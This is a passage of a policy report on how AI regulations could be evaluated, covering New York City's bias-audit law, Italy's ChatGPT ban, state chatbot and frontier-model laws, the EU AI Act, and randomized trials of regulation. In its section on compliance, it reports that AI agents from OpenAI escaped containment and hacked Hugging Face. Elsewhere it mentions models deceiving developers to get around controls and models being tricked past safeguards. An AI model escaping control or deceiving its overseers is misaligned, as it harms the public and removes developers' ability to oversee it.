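Even the Comptroller's count covers only companies that had published something, so it suggests that the city's checks were poor but doesn't show how many other companies should have posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department will fully adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the refusals they describe would leave the problem of missing audits largely unsolved.

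### Whether the audits reduce bias

The impact ratios are closer to an outcome measure, because they describe how a tool treats different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386 measurements. The two results are closer than they look, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53 percent if even one is below 0.8.

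Neither figure describes the typical hiring tool, because employers can withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 in fines, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

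The published ratios are also less exact than they look, since 83 percent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and that all of them were women. The women's selection rate would be 40/150 if the tool rejected them all and 90/150 if it selected them all. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Using bounds like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that in the worst case 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

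Some audits reveal almost nothing about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if there are too few real records. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random.

Comparing audits over time doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have improved the tool, or a different set of people might have applied. The reports often don't give enough detail to tell which.

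Researchers can't tell from the audits whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or left it unchanged. They would need comparable figures from before July 2023 and from employers the law doesn't cover, but the law requires audits only from covered employers and only since it took effect. The city could get both sets of figures by asking companies that hire in New York and elsewhere for several years of hiring records. Researchers could also send employers matched fictitious applications, which would not require the companies' cooperation.

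### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Unlike the New York case, Italy's ban on ChatGPT has a comparison group, because people in neighbouring countries kept their access. The Italian data protection authority imposed the ban on 31 March 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train ChatGPT. The ban came without warning, so companies couldn't adapt in advance. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, and the authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after the company responded to its concerns.

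Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and four after. The ban had no clear effect on output overall. The chance that a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points from an average of 23 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1.

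Less experienced programmers seemed to do better during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Their chance of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points, which was only marginally significant, and a measure of how much of their proposed code other people accepted rose by almost half. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that they had been losing time to mistakes in ChatGPT's code that they couldn't spot. But the second increase is surprisingly large. Programmers could still use GitHub's own AI coding tool, and some may have got around the ban, since Italians' searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor rose suddenly after it began.

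The study covers thousands of users, but only one country with a ban and one week of results. To check for other causes, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the previous week and for the week before Good Friday in 2022, when there was no ban. They found no similar pattern, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. *Beyond Code* (2025) offers a further check because it estimates the effects of both the ban and its removal, with France or Portugal as the comparison. Unrelated events could be mistaken for these effects only if they coincided with both changes and worked in opposite directions.

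The choice of outcome also affects whether a rule looks harmful or helpful. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasized that Italian users were less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, which made the ban look harmful. The later version's main result made it look helpful to beginners.

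Studies of financial markets found larger costs. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed companies by about 9 percent during the ban. Losing one chatbot for a month is very unlikely to have reduced companies' value that much. If the estimate is right, investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules. Other technology news that month could also have affected the more exposed companies most.

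*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later article by the same team (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues), makes a tighter comparison, between Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same company. News about the company reached both groups, but only the Italians lost ChatGPT. They issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts, and software that detects AI-written text suggested that they used AI less. The second result is a useful measure of compliance because it indicates that the ban changed behaviour despite the workarounds.

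The other findings all measure outcomes, but those outcomes concern work and money. The authority acted to protect personal data, and none of these findings shows whether Italians' data became safer. They therefore can't show whether the ban did more good than harm.

These studies are also weak evidence about ordinary regulation, which usually changes a product instead of removing it. A law that required ChatGPT to delete personal data on request, for example, might have almost no effect on programmers. Companies normally have months or years to prepare for a law, and their customers have time to find substitutes, so the disruption in the first week after a product is removed is a poor guide to a law's effects in its third year. The product has also changed. Even if beginners in 2023 were better off without a chatbot that often wrote faulty code, beginners now might not be better off without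 today's coding agents.

### Companion chatbots and AI therapy

American states have chosen narrower rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner over many conversations. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

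| Provision | States, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All 12 |
| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | All 12 |
| Give extra protection to minors | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Escalate when signs of crisis are severe or repeated | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages | Colorado, Georgia (only for some services) |
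| Don't offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Connecticut |

New York has since gone further. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that, from 1 January 2027, will forbid companion chatbots from telling children that they are real people with emotions, flattering children, or encouraging secrecy. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) also reports that California passed a law in September requiring developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children and submit to an independent audit. The audit will be another measure of compliance, since it will check whether the developer obeys the law. More variety may follow, as Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

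Researchers comparing self-harm rates between these states first need to know whether the chatbots differ. If companies follow the strictest state's protocol for suicidal users everywhere, a comparison of states will miss the protocol's effect. Researchers could check by opening test accounts in a state that requires the protocol and one that doesn't, giving the same age and sending the same messages. In Connecticut, a company that can't rule out the listed harms may instead refuse to serve minors.

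Lawmakers' definitions also affect what a study can detect. Most of the 12 laws cover only chatbots that behave like people and keep up a relationship, while five states use broader wording. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get rules written that exempt some key products. Suppose the covered chatbots account for a fifth of all chatbot-related self-harm, and a law prevents a quarter of that fifth. The total then falls by only 5 percent, and by the earlier power calculation, a study would need almost 28 times as many incidents to detect that fall as to detect one of 25 percent.

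Nine of the laws haven't taken effect, so they have no outcome data yet. In the states where laws are in force, the companies' own crisis figures would be a poor measure of outcomes. A better protocol that detects more suicidal users will increase referrals to crisis lines even if no more users are in distress. Hospital and death records don't have this problem, and they also exist in states without a law.

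The effects of New York's first law will be hard to isolate once the new restrictions start in January. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. If the company responds by making ChatGPT safer everywhere, the state laws will have less harm to prevent.

Tobey and colleagues list eight states with laws solely about mental-health chatbots. Nevada, Utah and Illinois came first, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. The laws restrict chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals or offering licensed care. An evaluator would have to look for harm as well as benefit, because some people who lose a therapy chatbot may get no help. Others may take the same problems to a general chatbot that never claims to be a therapist, so a fall in the use of therapy apps wouldn't show that people had stopped relying on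 AI for care.

### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado postponed its 2024 AI act, then replaced it in May 2026 before its duty of care, meant to prevent discrimination, could produce any results. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

Arguments over Colorado's 2024 act continued after the state repealed it. In July, a federal proposal singled out the repealed act, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In early October, enforcement was still on hold because of xAI's suit against the 2024 act, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

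Colorado's replacement law focuses less on the technology and more on what happens to people, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). A company must tell people when it uses AI to influence a decision about matters such as a job, loan or home. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the AI's role and let the person correct wrong data. Researchers may learn whether these explanations and corrections help people.

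California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover different cases. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only if the business decides without a human reviewer who understands the output, considers other information and has the power to change the decision. Colorado's law applies if the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. An employer whose recruiter reviews every AI ranking would therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California. California employers could avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software. As in New York City, regulators would then learn little about how companies treat applicants from the number that comply.

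Comparing Colorado with California would also measure one rule against another. Researchers could test whether either rule helps at all by comparing loan approvals and denials in each of the two states with those in states that have no such rule.

The start date may mark a less abrupt change than it seems to. The state attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October, and has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the promise isn't binding and leaves these words undefined. The Chamber wants at least twelve more months, or staged dates for different duties. Another general delay would postpone any results, but staged dates could help evaluators.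 If companies had to offer human review in January and explanations in July, researchers could look for a separate change after each date. Crenshaw also complains that the state has published no estimate of what the rules will cost. Evaluators could compare such an estimate with what companies actually spend.

### Which rules could teach regulators most

The chatbot protections for children are the most promising rules to study. Researchers could compare the many states that have them with the many that don't. Most of the protections start on known dates in 2027, and hospitals already record patients' ages and injuries. Because only a few states require age estimation or escalation, researchers may be able to study those provisions separately. These comparisons depend on companies offering different versions in different states, which researchers could check with test accounts before paying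 for a larger study.

Colorado's replacement law and California's rules come next. Lenders and employers make so many decisions that researchers could detect even a small change in approval rates. But there are only two states to study, their rules differ, and companies have some freedom to argue that they aren't covered.

More states have adopted AI-therapy laws, but these laws rank lower because patients can switch to general chatbots and few records show where someone sought help. Local Law 144 currently ranks below them. It has been in force longer than any of the state laws, but it applies in only one city, and evaluators have no list of covered employers and no figures from before it took effect. The city could raise the law's ranking by collecting past hiring records.

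Italy's ChatGPT ban had the most clearly defined start and the best comparison groups of these rules, but it lasted only four weeks. Researchers can still refine their estimates of the harm from losing ChatGPT in April 2023, but few regulators need those estimates. Colorado's original act offers the least evidence about effects, because no company ever had to comply with it.

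## State and European rules for developers of the most capable models

California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers of the most capable AI models to plan for severe risks, describe their plans and report serious incidents. Unlike chatbot and hiring laws, these rules don't apply only to particular uses of AI. Different legislatures passed them and they start on different dates, but they give regulators much less to compare than the chatbot laws do, because the leading developers have to follow all the developer rules.

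### What the rules require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft and decide whether to release them.

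The framework has to deal with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions.

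The EU's AI Act is broader than the American rules. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by the think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models as posing a "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation.

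| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | Under the code; a summary is enough |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
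| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

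All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to promise little or stay vague. The largest penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

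### Why the laws hardly form an experiment

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The table shows five leading developers and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Developer | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
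| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No, by a 2025 estimate | No, by the same estimate | No, by the same estimate | Only if a model reaches 10²⁵ operations or the AI Office designates it |

The state columns are partly guesswork, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company used. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that the companies expect the rules to cover them.

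None of the five could serve as a comparison group for the others. Researchers also can't compare Californians with Texans, because both get much the same models. The different start dates don't help either. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the developers it covers will already have spent a year under California's, so a difference-in-differences study would have no untreated group to compare them with.

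Even if one developer were exempt, the catastrophes the state laws are meant to prevent would be too rare to study by counting them. By the earlier power calculation, such a study could take centuries or millennia.

The states also chose not to test different rules. New York's original bill differed markedly from California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a remarkably rapid "Sacramento Effect" in *The new frontier*. Illinois then modelled its law on the other two, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

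The EU's rules are less similar, but they weren't developed independently of the American ones. CSIS finds that many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups shaped both. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group for the EU's code. CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and doubts that Europe simply exported its model. The four governments' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

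### Developers just above and below the thresholds

When evaluators lack a comparison group, they can sometimes use a legal threshold to find one. If a rule applies to factories with 50 or more workers, those with 49 and 51 are probably much alike, so a difference in accidents between them may be due to the rule. SB 53's computing threshold could in principle be used the same way.

But this method needs many cases near the threshold and companies that can't choose which side they fall on. Epoch AI's list had only about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, besides the three above. A developer that wanted to avoid the law could also use just too little computing power to be covered. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the number of covered companies and models could grow rapidly by 2030. That would give researchers more cases, but California's Department of Technology must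 recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they still describe the frontier. If legislators keep raising the threshold, the models above it will always be the most advanced ones.

DeepSeek shows how misleading the comparison could be. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold. It also cited tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which these models were far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests took place before SB 53 was in force, but someone who saw the results today might credit the law with making the covered models safer.

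The revenue threshold is no better as a basis for comparison. A company that trains a frontier model but earns $490 million still has to report critical incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Comparing it with a company that earns $510 million would test only the additional duties, such as the safety framework, and in most years there may be no such pair to compare.

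Because the American and European computing thresholds differ, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to California's. Regulators may still struggle to compare the rules' effects, because if the developer makes the model safer to satisfy the EU, Californians will probably get the safer version too.

### Before and after

Researchers could instead compare each developer with its own past. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies' safety practices repeatedly, which provides some of the necessary records. According to its 2025 index, quoted by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If all seven reported such testing in 2027, that would be progress.

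It would be hard to say what caused any change in developers' practices. The EU's duties for these models began only five months before SB 53, and the models have become much more capable, which gives developers their own reasons to test more. Leading developers had also signed voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, before either law applied, and according to SB 53, the major ones had already made publishing a framework standard practice. Simply comparing 2024 with 2026 would therefore credit the law with work that was already under way.

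There isn't even a consistent record of earlier incidents, because developers had no duty to report them to California before 2026. A rise from no reports to five could simply reflect the start of reporting.

### The start of audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin on 1 January 2028. Its requirement that developers publish a framework starts the same day, which would normally make the effects of the two requirements impossible to separate. But large developers already have to publish frameworks under California law, so the audit will be the main change. Researchers could check whether developers keep their promises more reliably once audits begin.

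Here too, every large developer receives the same treatment on the same date. Developers have known about the audit requirement since the summer of 2026 and may fix problems before the first auditor arrives, which would make the audits look less useful than they were. Some may hire auditors early. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's framework already includes commitments to third-party audits. No auditor will have examined the same questions under the same rules in 2027, so the first reports can't show an improvement.

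Regulators could learn a little about the audit duty's effects from companies that grow past the revenue threshold later. Illinois gives each company 90 days after it crosses the threshold before the duty applies, so their first audits would fall on different dates. But there would be few such companies, and they would probably be newer and faster-growing than the companies used for comparison.

The start date of Illinois's audits could also become less useful as a point of comparison. California has passed laws to accredit voluntary verifiers and to register AI auditors, but neither law requires developers to hire them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November 2026 a state report recommended requiring independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting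 even stronger* (2026). If legislators agree quickly, developers may face outside checks before Illinois's audits begin. Congress could also stop states from requiring audits, depending on how a federal law treated duties that states had already enacted.

### Compliance so far

The early evidence on compliance is mixed. The Future of Life Institute finds that developers' new frameworks are fuller than before but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Because American and European deadlines were both approaching, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from SB 53 and how much from the EU's code. The institute's index grades what companies publish and report, so it can't establish that they follow their frameworks in practice.

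California has no routine way to check whether developers comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing for a stronger federal law, but the text of SB 53 supports its objection, since the law requires no audits or inspections.

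The incident rules have already failed to cover a serious event. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said this fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as an incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

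New York and Illinois copied this definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have led to a report either. The EU's code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, might have covered the hack.

Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and annual summaries don't begin until 2027. A summary that lists no incidents would be as ambiguous as the missing bias audits in New York City.

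### What regulators can still learn

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected, so the law makes companies disclose what they know about the risks. On this view, regulators should check whether the disclosures are informative, which they can do without a comparison group.

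Researchers can start by counting how many promises in the frameworks include a number, a deadline or a named decision-maker. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, California's SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so researchers can also read why the company changed its promises. From January 2027, New York will require developers to describe the measures "in detail", which California does not. If several companies add detail that month and cite New York's law, that would be reasonable evidence that the wording mattered. But companies can choose which reasons to give, and a detailed framework may still be weak.

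The laws may also allow a fair comparison of reporting deadlines. If a model caused a reportable incident in March 2027, its developer would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois but 15 days to tell California. Officials could compare the reports to see whether the early ones were accurate enough to act on, or whether the extra days produced a better explanation. Differences between the reports couldn't be due to the incident or the company, since both would be the same. If the company sent its first report to all three states, that would show that the longer deadline wasn't needed.

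The regulators' powers differ too. California's emergency services office collects the reports and the attorney general can sue, but changing the main definitions takes a new law. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator that can write rules and ask for more information after an incident. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as subject to the strictest duties. The next event like the Hugging Face hack should show which of these powers lets an agency respond soonest, though the fastest response may not be a good one.

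Illinois's auditors will add the first regular outside check. They must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. If auditors find that developers often break promises they publicly claimed to keep, other states will have good reason to distrust unaudited frameworks. If they find almost no violations, either the developers are complying or the audits are too shallow. Illinois bars financial ties between auditor and developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

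Audit fees should also be among the easier compliance costs to measure, because no other state requires these audits, but a developer that writes one framework for several governments can't sensibly divide its cost among them. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running their laws, so other states should be able to see what such a law costs a government to run.

### Agreement before results

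The states may have converged on a sensible shared standard. A developer can prepare one framework instead of several, and regulators who use the same definition can pool their incident reports, much as a national crash definition made reports on self-driving cars comparable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* says the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI backs the shared text as a form of "reverse federalism". If the same companies must obey every law, fifty different frameworks would have cost more without creating a comparison group.

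The less favourable reading is that the states agreed before anyone had results from these laws. New York adopted California's approach less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and Illinois legislators passed their version two months later. The approach they copied was also a compromise. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), and New York dropped a similar requirement.

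CSIS nevertheless describes the states as laboratories, because the most demanding bills failed while modest ones became law. Those outcomes show which rules can become law, but not how well the rules work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, so nobody learned what that duty would cost developers or what harm it would prevent. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom revived parts of the bill in September 2026 after a series of incidents with rogue AI. The recommendations that followed in November include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom changed course because of the incidents, without waiting for evidence on how well SB 53 worked.

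Both readings are partly right. A common reporting form and common definitions save effort and make the data more useful. But because California, New York and Illinois share a high threshold for what counts as an incident, all three could miss the same warning signs. New York could lower the threshold in practice by using its rulemaking power to ask developers about less serious events. California and Illinois could then see whether those reports are useful before changing their own laws.

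## Controlled trials of regulation and regulatory sandboxes

Researchers who compare jurisdictions have to work with the rules legislatures happened to pass, and when they passed them. A government can make a fairer comparison by using a lottery to choose which people or companies a rule applies to. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything except the rule, including things nobody measured. Researchers can then expect parallel trends instead of having to assume them.

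Governments have run controlled trials of rules on welfare, workplace safety, pollution audits and share trading. Utah, Texas and the EU have turned to regulatory sandboxes for AI. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises chosen companies under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time.

### The bargain over welfare waivers

From 1962, Section 1115 of the Social Security Act let the federal government excuse a state from parts of national welfare law so the state could try something new. The main programme involved was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which paid cash to poor families. *Evaluating Welfare Reform Waivers under Section 1115* (Harvey, Camasso and Jagannathan, 2000) describes 1987 to 1996 as an especially active period for applications. Each application had to include a plan for evaluating the changes.

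States wanted the freedom to change their welfare programmes, for instance by letting parents keep more of their benefits when they found work. The federal government paid at least half of the benefits and didn't want these changes to increase its spending. To check whether they did, officials needed to know what each state would have spent under the old rules, so they often kept a randomly chosen group of families on those rules.

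The bargain gave states a reason to measure results when they might otherwise have left that work to their neighbours. But federal officials did little to choose which ideas were tested. *Waivers and Welfare "Reform"* found no case before 30 August 1993 in which these officials had refused a state's request for a demonstration project, and they granted some waivers within thirty days. *The New State Welfare Initiatives* criticizes the first Bush administration, and tentatively the Clinton administration, for having no vision of how state trials would improve national policy.

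Some trials produced useful answers. Minnesota let working parents keep more of their benefits and required many long-term recipients to take part in job services. Single parents who had been on welfare for a long time then worked more and had higher incomes than the control group. But random assignment couldn't capture every effect of a new rule. A strict rule may discourage people from applying for welfare, and a trial that enrols only applicants and recipients will miss them. Families in the control group may also hear about a new time limit on the news and act as if it applied to them. Congress replaced the national programme in 1996, while several of the trials were still running.

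Minnesota's trial was one of the models for Jobs-Plus, a trial in public housing from 1998 to 2003 that Wiseman and Owen (2018) describe in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*. The federal housing department and its partners offered tenants help finding work, encouraged neighbours to share job leads, and changed the rent rules so tenants who earned more kept more of the money. They randomly assigned whole housing developments within each city, so neighbours in the same development faced the same rules.

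At the four sites that carried out the full Jobs-Plus programme, residents' earnings rose by 16 percent, or $1,300 a year, and the gain lasted seven years. This figure leaves out sites that didn't fully adopt the programme, so it describes the effect of Jobs-Plus when it is well run. Welfare use also dropped steeply where Jobs-Plus operated, but the researchers concluded that the national economy and other national changes were the likely cause. Without comparison developments, officials might have credited the programme with that drop.

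### Random safety inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so the effect of inspections is hard to measure, just like the effect of a law passed after a bad year. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. The 95 percent confidence intervals, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, are about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs.

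The team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order employers to fill them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even when it makes the workplace safer. For example, Levine (2012) told Congress that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after regulators heavily fined a few of them for poor records.

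The evidence on employment is fairly reassuring, although finding no detectable job loss does not prove there was none. The estimate was a 2.7 percent rise, with an interval from a 0.5 percent fall to a 5.8 percent rise. For sales, the interval ran from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise, so a substantial loss was still possible.

Levine told Congress that the inspections could be analysed like a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor disagreed when it reviewed the study, and classed it as nonexperimental. The researchers had no list of the firms that entered the lottery, so they couldn't identify the losers and had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The department still found the two groups similar before the inspections and rated the evidence as moderate. California could have had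 a true randomized trial if it had kept the list.

The same researchers then studied a federal programme that aimed to inspect the most hazardous workplaces in the country. It couldn't afford to visit them all, so for many it used a lottery to decide which to inspect. *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), the plan for this randomized controlled trial, put the study's cost at only about $153,000. The cost was low because government agencies and others already collected the data.

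*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports results for 13,251 workplaces. Over the year of selection and the next three, workplaces selected for inspection by lottery had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not selected. The result had a p-value of 0.07, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

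That 3 percent understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces were inspected, and inspectors later visited 24 percent of those that lost the lottery. Dividing by 0.80 gives the summary's estimate of about 4 percent per inspection. Dividing by the difference between the two shares, 0.56, gives about 5 percent, though this is rough because the two groups' inspections happened at different times. In the published study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a 9 percent reduction, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. They also calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

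These studies test enforcement and leave the safety rules unchanged. Levine argues that they also provide indirect evidence about the rules, since enforcing expensive and useless rules would have produced costs without benefits. But they can't measure how much the threat of inspection improves safety at places that inspectors don't visit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. By the time regulators invited researchers to test a reform in 2009, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

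*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

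Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for one major air pollutant, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, while only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join the trial can't explain the improvement.

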